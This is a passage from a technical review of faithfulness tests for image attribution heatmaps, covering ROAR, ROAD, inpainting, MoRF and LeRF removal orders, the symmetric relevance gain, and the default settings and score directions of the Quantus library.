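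The original network has never learned to interpret masks, so it is less prone to this problem, although it may still recognise a familiar outline. A fixed grid makes the outline less recognisable because its squares cannot trace an object closely, but the positions of the removed squares still show roughly where the object was.

### ROAD: filling in from the neighbours

Rong and colleagues proposed to make the mask harder to recognise. Their replacement, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, solving a system of linear equations gives all the missing values at once. The method then adds a little random noise to prevent a network from recognising the filled pixels by their exact averages.

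The resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), leaves the original network unchanged. Rong and colleagues evaluated it by ranking eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different conditions and comparing the rankings. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
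| MoRF and LeRF, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With retraining and original network, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With retraining and original network, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since the rankings with and without retraining are so similar, Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary with this replacement. Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

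Two tests may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that either is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry heatmaps. This makes sense for tests that remove single pixels, because the neighbours of scattered pixels largely restore the missing content. Much information is lost only when the heatmap selects solid areas.

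A region test removes solid squares for every heatmap, which should weaken this bias. But the imputation also works less well on solid squares. All the neighbours of a pixel in the middle of a large square are missing too, so the equations fill the square with a smooth blend of the colours along its border, which looks much like a strong blur.

### Training once on random damage

A tester can avoid both ROAR's leak and its repeated retraining by training a single network on images damaged at random positions. These positions are unrelated to the class, so the network cannot learn the class from them, and the same network can be used to test every attribution method.

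In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) altered the images in about half of the training batches. In those batches, they set random pixels to zero (up to 30% of pixels for ImageNet) and added zero-filled squares up to 10 pixels wide. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101, and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

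They then scored heatmaps by the area between the logit curves for LeRF and MoRF, where higher is better and a random order gets 0. On Food-101, the training changed the ranking considerably:

| Heatmap | Ordinary training | Training with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient times input, with signs | 8.7 | 66.0 |
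| Gradient times input, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad times input, with signs | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

After the new training, removing pixels with negative scores first raised the logit, as it should if they are evidence against the class. In the ordinary network the logit fell immediately. Brocki and Chung suspect that artefacts had hidden this effect there.

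That may be right, but their comparison changes both the heatmaps and the test. The heatmaps in the last column explain the newly trained network, whose gradients may be easier to interpret, so higher scores could come from better heatmaps as well as from a better test. The training must also match the test, and squares of at most 10 pixels may not prepare a network for much larger patches.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) matches the deletions in training exactly to those in testing. The researchers divide each image into equal patches and fine-tune an existing network for 30 passes through the training set, with one random patch deleted in half of the images. During the test, they delete one patch at a time and restore it before deleting the next. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between the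 fall in the logit when each patch is deleted and the sum of the heatmap scores in that patch.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy on intact photographs slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. Deleting the most damaging patches lowered the original network's accuracy by 34.2 percentage points and the fine-tuned network's by 23.0, so fine-tuning avoided about a third of the loss. Unfamiliarity with deleted patches cannot explain the remaining loss, since the fine-tuned network had seen many of them. Hesse and colleagues argue that fine-tuning hardly changes what the network has learned, but the fine-tuned network is still different from the original.

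IDSDS avoids the accumulating damage of Region Perturbation and Selectivity, but unlike them, it cannot detect evidence that exists in several places, such as the two wheels of a bicycle. Its score also doesn't reflect detail within a patch, although Hesse and colleagues got similar rankings with 16 and 64 patches.

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods and found, as Brocki and Chung had, that signed scores often beat absolute values. But under ROAR, squaring the scores, which removes their signs, improved plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. All three remedies address the out-of-distribution problem, but their results differ on whether keeping the signs helps. This is probably because ROAR retrains the network after removing information, whereas the other two test a fixed network, in which evidence against a class can lower the logit.

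### Filling the hole with a diffusion model

Inpainting keeps the original network and changes only what fills the removed region. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) use it in *IBO* on microscope images of lymph-node tissue. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on healthy tissue only. To fill a hole, the model starts from noise and combines its own content with the known surroundings at every step. It also repeatedly adds noise back and removes it so that the new content fits its surroundings.

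Training only on healthy tissue avoids the problem of the dog's ear, because the training data contains no tumours. There is no equivalent training set for ordinary photographs, because no general class of images looks like dog photographs but lacks evidence for "dog".

Afshar and colleagues divided each heatmap into five levels of importance and replaced the top four one after another. They measured the difference between the original and altered images with LPIPS, which compares a separate network's internal responses to the two images. Lower values mean the images are more similar.

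| Replacement | After the first level | After all four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.111 | 0.557 |
| Random values from the image's histogram | 0.084 | 0.462 |
| Mean colour | 0.080 | 0.452 |
| Noisy linear imputation | 0.078 | 0.454 |
| Blur | 0.070 | 0.390 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 0.038 | 0.218 |

They treat a low value as a sign that an image is close to the training data. But a replacement that leaves the content in place also gets a low value, which probably gives blur an advantage. A perfect replacement of a tumour would have to differ visibly from the original. The table does support the concern about noisy linear imputation in larger areas, where its results are no closer to the original than the mean colour.

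Afshar and colleagues also used each replacement to rank seven methods related to Grad-CAM. They compared these rankings with a reference ranking based on how much each method's heatmaps overlapped with tumour areas marked by experts. Inpainting put five of the seven methods in the same position as the reference ranking, while the best alternatives put three.

This is weak evidence for inpainting as a test of faithfulness. Overlap with a tumour shows whether a heatmap matches what an expert sees, but the network may rely on other tissue. Five of the seven methods also had nearly the same overlap (0.644 to 0.648), so their correct order is close to arbitrary. The same methods came first and last with all six replacements, so the two clear differences did not depend on which replacement was used.

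Inpainting with a diffusion model takes considerable computation. Afshar and colleagues trained their model for 140 epochs on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used the same type of processor for inpainting. They evaluated only 100 tissue samples and say that repeated inpainting may be impractical for large collections.

### The same comparison with two replacements

A less demanding precaution is to run the test twice, replacing regions with different content each time. *MambaLIFT* uses the mean colour and blur on 1,000 photographs and two sizes of a network called VMamba, and scores each method by the area between its LeRF and MoRF curves. With the mean colour, the paper's new attribution method beats MambaLRP, an LRP variant, by 0.28 on the smaller network and 0.09 on the larger. With blur, the 95% confidence interval for its lead is 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller network and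 −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger. By criteria set in advance, the blur results make the new method non-inferior on the smaller network and equivalent on the larger, but no longer superior on either.

The lead over Integrated Gradients is more robust. On the smaller network, the interval for this lead is 1.54 to 1.70 with the mean colour and 1.18 to 1.34 with blur. The settings for both the new method and MambaLRP came from a search that used the mean colour, so the small advantage may partly result from tuning to that replacement.

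Poolpol and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients, were consistently the top two methods in the deletion test, but their order depended on the replacement. In later experiments, they blocked tokens inside the network because they considered this the most principled form of removal.

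Other 2026 papers also use more than one replacement. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) evaluates its heatmaps with both the mean colour and the imputation from ROAD. Averaging the scores over several replacements, as *Learn to Rank* does, makes the result depend less on any one of them but hides any differences between their scores.

A large difference can also reverse, as in the wafer study by Jia and colleagues. They compared a vision transformer, explained with attention rollout, which uses only attention weights, and three other networks, explained with Grad-CAM. When zeros replaced the removed regions, the transformer had an area under the curve of 0.211, and the others had 0.432 to 0.525 (lower is better). With blur, the order of the networks reversed. The comparison changes both the network and the heatmap, and networks may react differently to a damaged image. Blur may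 also be the less natural replacement here, because it creates intermediate values that no real wafer map contains, whereas zero (black) is one of the three values that occur in a wafer map.

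## The order of removal and what the curve can show

Region Perturbation and Selectivity use a heatmap only to rank the regions. If each region contributes to the output independently, the correct order gives the best possible curve. If regions interact, a heatmap can get a perfect score even though it ranks an essential region last. Removing the least relevant regions first reveals this error, and several scores now combine both orders of removal.

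### Only the ranking counts

Rescaling a heatmap does not change its AOPC or AUC if the regions stay in the same order. If the network relies on four regions almost equally, a heatmap that scores them 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 is badly misleading, but it gets the same AOPC and AUC as one that scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Squaring positive pixel scores preserves the ranking of the pixels but can change the ranking of the regions, which depends on their summed scores. A region with a single pixel of 9 goes from a sum of 9 to 81, while a region with nine pixels of 2 goes from 18 to 36, so the first region now ranks above the second.

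Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrated the problem on a photograph of a bird. They multiplied the scores of one heatmap by different factors and applied a softmax function. The four resulting maps ranged from broad to sharply focused but had identical areas under the curve.

The deletion correlation takes the size of the scores into account, as well as their order. The tester removes regions in the usual order and correlates the fall in output at each step with the score of the region removed. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, reached 0.57, while Grad-CAM and four other methods scored between 0.31 and 0.36. RISE ranked fourth of the six by area under the curve, so a method can be relatively good at estimating the size of the effects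 but mediocre at ordering them. The correlation still depends on the order of removal, because the fall at each step depends on which regions are already missing.

Regions with tied scores have no defined order of removal. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can leave large parts of a heatmap tied, so the order there depends on the tester's software. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses an arbitrary but fixed order for tied pixels. Shuffling them would avoid favouring one part of the image but would require repeated runs.

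### When the correct order cannot lose

Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from N regions,

f = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N,

and removing region i subtracts c_i, whatever else is missing. After k removals, the output is

f_k = f₀ − (total contribution of the k removed regions).

Removing regions in order from the largest contribution to the smallest makes the total contribution removed as large as possible at every step, so f_k is as low as possible. This order therefore gives the highest AOPC at every stopping point and the lowest AUC.

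For example, contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −1 with b = 0 give the outputs 8, 3, 0, −1 and 0. Swapping the first two regions gives 8, 5, 0, −1 and 0, which is worse after one removal and the same otherwise.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extended this result to any output that is an increasing function of such a sum. An increasing function preserves order, so the lowest curve stays the lowest. This covers logistic regression, where a single sum determines the probability. It does not cover a softmax over several classes, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. In Wang and Wang's three-class example, removing the input with the largest contribution raised the probability.

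The contributions also depend on the replacement value. In a linear model, replacing input x_i by a lowers the output by w_i(x_i − a), where w_i is the input's weight. Take two inputs with values 1 and 4 and weights 3 and 1. Replacing them by 0 lowers the output by 3 and 4 respectively, so the second input should be removed first. Replacing them by −1 lowers it by 6 and 5, which reverses the order.

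Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the way inputs are removed can decide which attribution method scores best. When zeros replace the inputs of a linear model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the product of gradient and input all give an optimal order. When the tester adds uniform noise to the inputs instead, the expected change in the output depends only on the weights, and the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A heatmap can therefore score worse than another, even on a linear model, because it describes the effect of a different kind of removal from the one tested.

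### When either of two regions is enough

Most networks are not additive. For example, given an image with four regions, R1 to R4, a network might output 1 if R1 or R2 is present and 0 otherwise. Its output is f = max(z₁, z₂), where z_i is 1 if region i is present and 0 if the tester has removed it. A network that recognises the bicycle from either wheel behaves this way.

A correct heatmap ranks R1 and R2 first, and removing regions in that order gives the outputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The first removal doesn't change the output, even though the removed region is correctly ranked first. The AOPC for this order is 0.6, the highest possible.

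A heatmap based on single removals gives R1 and R2 a score of zero, as it did for the wheels, so all four regions tie. If the tester breaks the ties at random, the average AOPC is 0.33, the same as for a random order.

A heatmap that ranks R1 first and R2 last gives scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and an AOPC of 0.2. Here, removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) shows that the heatmap misses the duplicate evidence.

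### When both regions are necessary

Suppose the output is 1 only while R1 and R2 are both present, so f = min(z₁, z₂). The correct heatmap gives the curve 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A heatmap that ranks R1 first and R2 last, behind two irrelevant regions, gives the same curve, because removing R1 already brings the output to zero and so the order of the remaining regions can't change the score.

A formula by Hama and colleagues explains the difference between the two networks. For a full run, the sum of the recorded outputs is

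Σ_k f_k = Σ_u (N − last(u) + 1) · Δ_u.

Here u runs over all sets of regions, including the empty set, and last(u) is the step that removes the last region in u. Δ_u is the part of the change in output that appears only once all the regions in u are gone. For the empty set, Δ_u is the starting output and last(u) is 0.

In the network that needs only one region, R1 and R2 have no individual effects and their joint effect is −1, so the sum depends on when the later of the two is removed. In the network that needs both, each has an individual effect of −1, and their joint effect is +1 because removing the second region lowers the output no further. This joint effect cancels the individual effect of the region removed later, so the sum depends only on when the earlier one is removed.

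Interactions also mean that a well-founded heatmap need not have the best curve. The following numbers correspond to a three-input case given by Hama and colleagues. The output starts at 5, and removing region 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Regions 1 and 2 overlap, so removing both lowers it by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Removing the regions in order of Shapley value gives outputs of 5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and an AOPC of 2.75. Removing region 3 before region 2 gives 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, and a higher AOPC of 2.875. Hama and colleagues do not consider either measure wrong, since Shapley values average over many orders and the removal test follows only one.

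### Removing the least relevant regions first

Samek and colleagues defined "least relevant first" (LeRF) in the appendix of their 2015 paper. It follows the same procedure as MoRF but removes the regions in reverse order, so step k removes the region at r_{L+1−k}.

When regions are removed from least to most relevant, the output under a good heatmap should stay close to its starting value until near the end, so a higher curve is better. The list must contain every region of the image. If it held only the top 100 squares, removal in reverse order would start with the hundredth most relevant square instead of the least relevant one.

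The table shows both removal orders for the two networks with four regions. The gap is the mean height of the LeRF curve minus that of the MoRF curve.

| Regions needed | Ranking | MoRF outputs | LeRF outputs | MoRF mean | LeRF mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 or R2 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| R1 or R2 | R1, R3, R4, R2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
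| R1 and R2 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R1 and R2 | R1, R3, R4, R2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the network needs both regions, LeRF reveals the error in the heatmap that ranks R2 last, because it removes R2 first and the output drops sharply. When either region alone is enough, that heatmap gets a perfect LeRF score, and only MoRF reveals the error.

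In an additive network, LeRF provides no information beyond MoRF. The k lowest-ranked regions and the other N − k make up the whole image, so the LeRF output after k removals and the MoRF output after N − k removals always add up to f₀ + f_N. If one heatmap's MoRF curve is lower on average than another's, its LeRF curve is higher by the same average amount. With complete runs and the same replacement, a difference between how MoRF and LeRF rank heatmaps is a sign that regions interact.

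### Random order and the area between the curves

Removing regions in a random order shows how much of the fall comes from damaging the image at all. The tester averages the curves over many random orders or many images. After k of the N regions have been removed, each region is missing with probability k/N, so in an additive network the average curve is a straight line from the first output to the last.

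Interactions between regions bend this line. In the four-region examples, the random curve has a mean height of 0.67 when either region is enough and 0.33 when both are necessary. It would be 0.5 for an additive network whose output also falls from 1 to 0. A MoRF curve with a mean height of 0.4 is therefore much better than chance when either region is enough, but worse than chance when both are necessary.

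Samek and colleagues also defined the area between the perturbation curves, or ABPC:

ABPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ under LeRF) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ under MoRF) ] ⟩.

This is the gap in the table, averaged over the test images. A random order has an expected score of zero, because its reverse is also a random order. Hama and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their version of the score, with or without interactions. However, a score of zero does not show that a heatmap is useless. The heatmap that ranks R1 first and R2 last also scores zero, although it identifies one of the two important regions.

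Samek and colleagues used ABPC to choose a replacement, testing with LRP heatmaps and photographs from SUN397. They wanted one that removes the evidence for the class when it covers relevant regions but not when it covers irrelevant ones. With a narrow blur or average colours, the MoRF curve fell slowly. Uniform noise, and random colours drawn to match the statistics of photographs, made both curves fall faster but left a larger gap between them. The researchers noted that ABPC depends on the heatmap, the class score and the replacement, so it can be used to compare one of these only if the other two stay fixed.

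### Deletion and insertion

Many later papers use a pair of tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced the attribution method of the same name. RISE runs the network on thousands of copies of an image, each darkened by a different random mask. A pixel's score is the network's average output over the copies in which the pixel is visible.

The deletion test is MoRF with single pixels. It sets a batch of the highest-ranked pixels to zero in each step and measures the area under the curve of the softmax probability. The insertion test starts with a strongly blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here a good heatmap makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better.

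Petsiuk and colleagues had a separate reason for each replacement. If the tester inserts an oval region into a plain grey image, the network may classify the result as a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids such sharp outlines. But blur works poorly for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

Hama and colleagues give an example with a photograph of an albatross and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The area under the deletion curve was 0.27 with black as the replacement and 0.98 with blur. With blur, the probability must have stayed high until nearly the whole image was replaced.

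The next table shows the ImageNet results of Petsiuk and colleagues. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for copies of the image with different superpixels removed.

| Attribution method | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
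| Moving square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

All four columns rank the methods in the same order. RISE may have an advantage because it makes its heatmaps by setting parts of the image to zero, much as the deletion test does.

Insertion is LeRF in reverse if both tests use the same replacement. Restoring the top ten regions to a fully replaced image gives the same image as removing all but those ten from the original. The two curves therefore contain the same outputs in opposite order, so their areas are equal and insertion can be used to find only the same errors as LeRF.

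*MambaLRP* reports only pixel flipping, on the grounds that flipping and insertion give identical results over a complete run. This is true if insertion adds the least relevant pixels first, because it then produces the same images in reverse order. The insertion test of Petsiuk and colleagues adds the most relevant pixels first, so it produces different images. For the network that needs both R1 and R2, the heatmap that ranks R2 last gets a perfect deletion score and the worst possible insertion score.

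The two tests can also disagree on real data. Hama and colleagues scored individual predictions of a network trained on electron collisions at CERN, using a method that approximates Shapley values. The correlation between insertion and deletion scores ranged from 0.82 to −0.28, depending on how they chose the replacement values.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion is less trustworthy than deletion on photographs. They ran both tests with 11 replacements and used the network's internal representations to measure how far the altered images were from the training data. About 80% of the area under the insertion curves came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the area under the deletion curves came from images close to the training data. Insertion rankings were more stable across replacements than deletion rankings, but they do not take this as a sign of quality. Every insertion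 run starts with a very unusual image, so the test favours heatmaps whose top pixels make the image recognisable in a few steps.

### Why the two directions rank methods differently

Blücher and colleagues found that MoRF and LeRF can contradict each other systematically. When they filled the removed regions with content from a random training image, MoRF ranked Integrated Gradients first, followed by LRP and the plain gradient. LeRF ranked LRP first, then the gradient, then Integrated Gradients. When they used diffusion inpainting instead, the two rankings were exactly the other way round.

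Their explanation starts with the random curve. Let R be its mean height, measured in softmax probability. The improvement of a heatmap over the random order is

MoRF gain = R − MoRF height,

LeRF gain = LeRF height − R.

Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the MoRF gain cannot exceed R and the LeRF gain cannot exceed 1 − R. If a disruptive replacement reduces R to 0.2, even a perfect heatmap can gain at most 0.2 under MoRF. Good and mediocre heatmaps then get similar MoRF scores, and small disturbances can change their ranking. The LeRF gain can reach up to 0.8, which leaves more room to separate them. If a gentle replacement keeps R at 0.7, MoRF has more room than LeRF.

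The four-region examples follow the same pattern. When either region is enough, R is 0.67, and the correct heatmap gains 0.27 under MoRF and 0.13 under LeRF. When both are necessary, R is 0.33 and the two gains are swapped.

Blücher and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring how far apart the curves of different attribution methods were. As R grew, the distance between MoRF curves increased (correlation 0.88) and the distance between LeRF curves decreased (correlation −0.92).

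They also treat R as a measure of a replacement's reliability, because a high random curve means that the network still recognises the original class in the altered images. On this view, MoRF separates heatmaps best when the replacement is reliable, and LeRF when it is unreliable. LeRF rankings, however, were most consistent at medium values of R. R can also be high because inpainting has restored some of the removed evidence, so a high value does not prove that the replacement is good.

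### Symmetric relevance gain

To use both directions, Blücher and colleagues add the two gains:

SRG = MoRF gain + LeRF gain = LeRF height − MoRF height.

Blücher and colleagues call the result the symmetric relevance gain. R cancels out, and the upper limit is 1 whatever the replacement. The score is essentially the ABPC of 2015, and they acknowledge that Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix that later researchers ignored. *Poly-CAM* (2022) had also subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues added the explanation of why one direction is not enough, and a large test.

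They combined five replacements with four region counts, from 25 to 5,000, and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The replacements were the mean colour, a colour from the same image, content from a training image, a simple inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. For each of the 40 combinations, they ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF 23, but SRG produced only 7. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods or of methods near the bottom. With MoRF or LeRF alone, even the top places changed, so a researcher could have picked a combination that favoured a particular method.

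The scores themselves were also more stable with SRG. Across the 40 combinations, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains. When a change in setup raised one gain, it usually lowered the other by a similar amount, so their total changed little.

In a final comparison with 25 superpixels and the simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values had the highest SRG, 0.47. LRP scored 0.35 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. A method that removes one region at a time from the intact image scored 0.33, and one that adds a single region to a fully replaced image scored 0.25.

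The four-region examples suggest why Shapley values did best. If either region is enough, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero. If both are necessary, adding one at a time to an empty image also gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each region 0.5 in both cases, because they are computed from every combination of regions. They also had the advantage of using the same inpainting as the test. When Blücher and colleagues computed them with the mean colour instead, their score fell to 0.40, still higher than LRP's. Shapley values take more computation than LRP, which needs only one backward pass through the network.

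Other researchers have adopted the combined score. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* uses SRG with ten removal steps, and *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports ABPC on 200 photographs. The combined score doesn't show which end of the ranking is wrong, so a tester who cares mainly about the most relevant regions still needs the MoRF curve.

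Picard and colleagues dispute that SRG makes the choice of replacement unimportant. They tested more attribution methods and replacements and found that the SRG rankings still changed with the replacement. The linear model explains why this can happen. In that model, MoRF and LeRF always agree, but the correct order when regions are replaced with zeros can differ from the correct order under another value. SRG combines the two directions, so it cannot remove a disagreement that affects both equally.

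## Running the two tests in software

Quantus, an open-source Python library for evaluating explanations, implements both tests with nearly identical default settings. With these defaults, Region Perturbation removes only about an eighth of a typical photograph, while Selectivity removes all of it. The documentation marks lower scores as better for both tests, which fits Selectivity but is very probably wrong for Region Perturbation when it removes regions in its default order.

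### The default settings

The user gives Quantus a network, some images, the class to explain for each image, and either finished heatmaps or a method for computing them. By default, both tests use patches of 8 by 8 pixels, paint them black and record the softmax probability of the class. For Region Perturbation, the user can also set the order of removal (MoRF, LeRF or random) and the maximum number of regions, which is 100 by default. Selectivity has neither setting and always starts with the highest-scoring patch.

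| Setting | Region Perturbation, Quantus | Region Perturbation, 2015 | Selectivity, Quantus | Selectivity, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size in pixels | 8×8 | 9×9 | 8×8 | 4×4 |
| Replacement | Black | Uniform noise | Black | Black |
| Output | Softmax probability | Any non-negative class score | Softmax probability | Logit |
| Order | MoRF, LeRF or random | MoRF, with a random order for comparison | MoRF | MoRF |
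| Regions removed | At most 100 | 100 | No limit | No limit |

Quantus's version of Region Perturbation differs from the original most in how it replaces the removed regions. It offers noise as an option but has no setting for repetitions like the ten that Samek and colleagues used, so the user has to run the test several times and average the results. Its version of Selectivity differs in the output it records, which is the logit only if the user turns the softmax function off.

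Quantus' developers point out in the *User guidelines* that the metrics' inventors have not verified these implementations. The developers say differences from the original metrics are likely, because papers often leave out the code, the exact formula or some of the settings.

Besides black and noise, a user can choose white, a mean value or, through another Quantus function, a blur with a filter 15 pixels wide. The documentation of the two tests lists these options but not their numerical values. "Black" may not be black in images from which the user has already subtracted the mean colour, so its value is worth checking.

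By default, both tests keep the signs of the heatmap scores. The example code in the documentation turns on absolute values, so if you copy it, the early steps of the test also remove regions that are strong evidence against the class.

### How much of the image each test removes

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 784 patches of 8 by 8 pixels if the patches lie side by side. Region Perturbation removes 100 of them, or 12.8% of the image. Selectivity removes all 784, so it needs almost eight times as many network runs. Stopping early can change which heatmap scores better, as the example with heatmaps A and B showed.

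For patches of p by p pixels that fit the image exactly, the share of the image that Region Perturbation removes with the default limit is

share = min(1, 100·p² / (height × width)).

| Patch size in pixels | Patches in a 224×224 image | Share removed with the default limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 3,136 | 3.2% |
| 8×8 | 784 | 12.8% |
| 14×14 | 256 | 39.1% |
| 16×16 | 196 | 51.0% |
| 32×32 | 49 | 100% |

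Changing only the patch size also changes how much of the image the test removes. To cover the same area as 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a run with patches of 4 by 4 pixels needs a limit of 400 patches.

The limit has no effect on small images. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has only nine whole patches of 8 by 8 pixels, or 16 if the library also counts the partial patches along two edges. With the 4 by 4 patches of the 2017 demonstration, it has 49. Each count is below the limit of 100, so Region Perturbation removes as much as Selectivity does. With 8 by 8 patches, the limit matters only for square images larger than 80 by 80 pixels. The tests could therefore agree on digits and disagree on photographs, even with the same settings.

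The limit also affects LeRF, since a run on a photograph with the default settings removes only the 100 least relevant patches. If the heatmap is good, the output should hardly change during these removals, which makes good and mediocre heatmaps hard to tell apart. Comparing complete MoRF and LeRF curves requires raising the limit to the total number of patches. Selectivity has no LeRF option, but reversing the sign of every heatmap score has the same effect if the library ranks patches by their sum or mean. Turning off the automatic rescaling of the heatmap then prevents it from possibly interfering with the signs.

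The Quantus library's *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* uses such different settings for the two tests that someone who copied both would be comparing two quite different experiments. For Region Perturbation, it replaces ten patches of 14 by 14 pixels with uniform noise, which covers 3.9% of the image. For Selectivity, it uses black patches of 56 by 56 pixels, and 16 of these cover the whole image.

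### Whether a lower score is better

Both tests return a list of numbers for each image, and a separate function computes the area under the curve. Whether a low area is good depends on what the numbers are. Take the two heatmaps from the AOPC example, for which the output started at 0.9:

| | First heatmap | Second heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs after each removal | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 |
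| Sum of outputs | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Falls from the starting output | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Sum of falls | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The first heatmap is better, so its sum is lower if the library returns outputs and higher if the library returns drops in output. The documentation gives the direction as "lower" for both tests but does not specify which quantity Region Perturbation returns.

The label fits Selectivity. According to the documentation, the test tracks the function value, which means the output. Results in *Hidden Monotonicity* support this. The paper used Quantus to score 19 heatmap settings on VGG-16, including a random control. It reports pixel flipping as the area under the fall in the logit, so higher is better. The four settings with the smallest fall over the first 20% of pixels also have the four highest Selectivity scores. If Selectivity returned the fall, one would expect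 those scores to be low.

Many of the Region Perturbation scores printed in the Quantus notebook are negative. A probability cannot be negative, so the scores must be differences between two outputs. For the fifth image, the scores with plain gradients rise from 1.5·10⁻⁸ to 2.8·10⁻⁸ and end at 2.2·10⁻⁸. With Integrated Gradients, the scores for the same image reach at most 2.3·10⁻⁸ but go down to −24·10⁻⁸. A small probability cannot fall by more than its starting value, but it can rise by much more. The scores therefore fit a starting probability of about 2.8·10⁻⁸, with positive scores for falls and negative scores for rises.

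If this reading is right, higher scores are better under MoRF, as with the original AOPC, and a user who followed the label would rank the heatmaps in reverse.

The documentation gives only one score direction for Region Perturbation, whichever order the user chooses. That label cannot be right for every order, because switching from MoRF to LeRF reverses whether a higher or lower score is better.

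A small experiment can show whether a given version of the library returns the network's outputs or the falls in those outputs. The user takes an image that the network classifies with near certainty and supplies a heatmap that ranks an empty corner first. The first number returned will be close to 1 if the library returns outputs and close to 0 if it returns falls.

The notebook's example provides little evidence about the attribution methods themselves. For all but one image, the probability of the chosen class never changes by more than 0.001, apparently because it was almost zero to begin with.

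### Ranking, overlaps and versions

The documentation does not specify how either test combines pixel scores into a score for each patch, although the choice between sum, mean and maximum can change the order of removal. It also does not specify whether the patches follow a fixed grid. If a patch could start at any pixel, a photograph would have 217 × 217 = 47,089 possible patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and the test would need a rule for overlaps. Skipping every patch that overlaps an earlier one would leave gaps too narrow for another patch, so a full run would usually remove fewer than the 784 patches in a fixed grid.

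Users can also check whether the patches follow the grid by writing their own replacement function, which both tests accept. The function can record which pixels it receives at each step. If a heatmap marks a single 8 by 8 block that straddles the grid lines and the test removes the block in one step, the patches do not follow the grid.

The library version also matters. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* lists several corrections that could change scores. Version 0.1.6 fixed an error in how the library creates patches, and version 0.2.2 fixed an error in the function that both tests use by default to replace patches. Versions 0.3.5 and 0.4.4 fixed problems with the softmax setting. For IROF, the superpixel test, version 0.3.2 corrected how removals accumulate and how the library counts segments.

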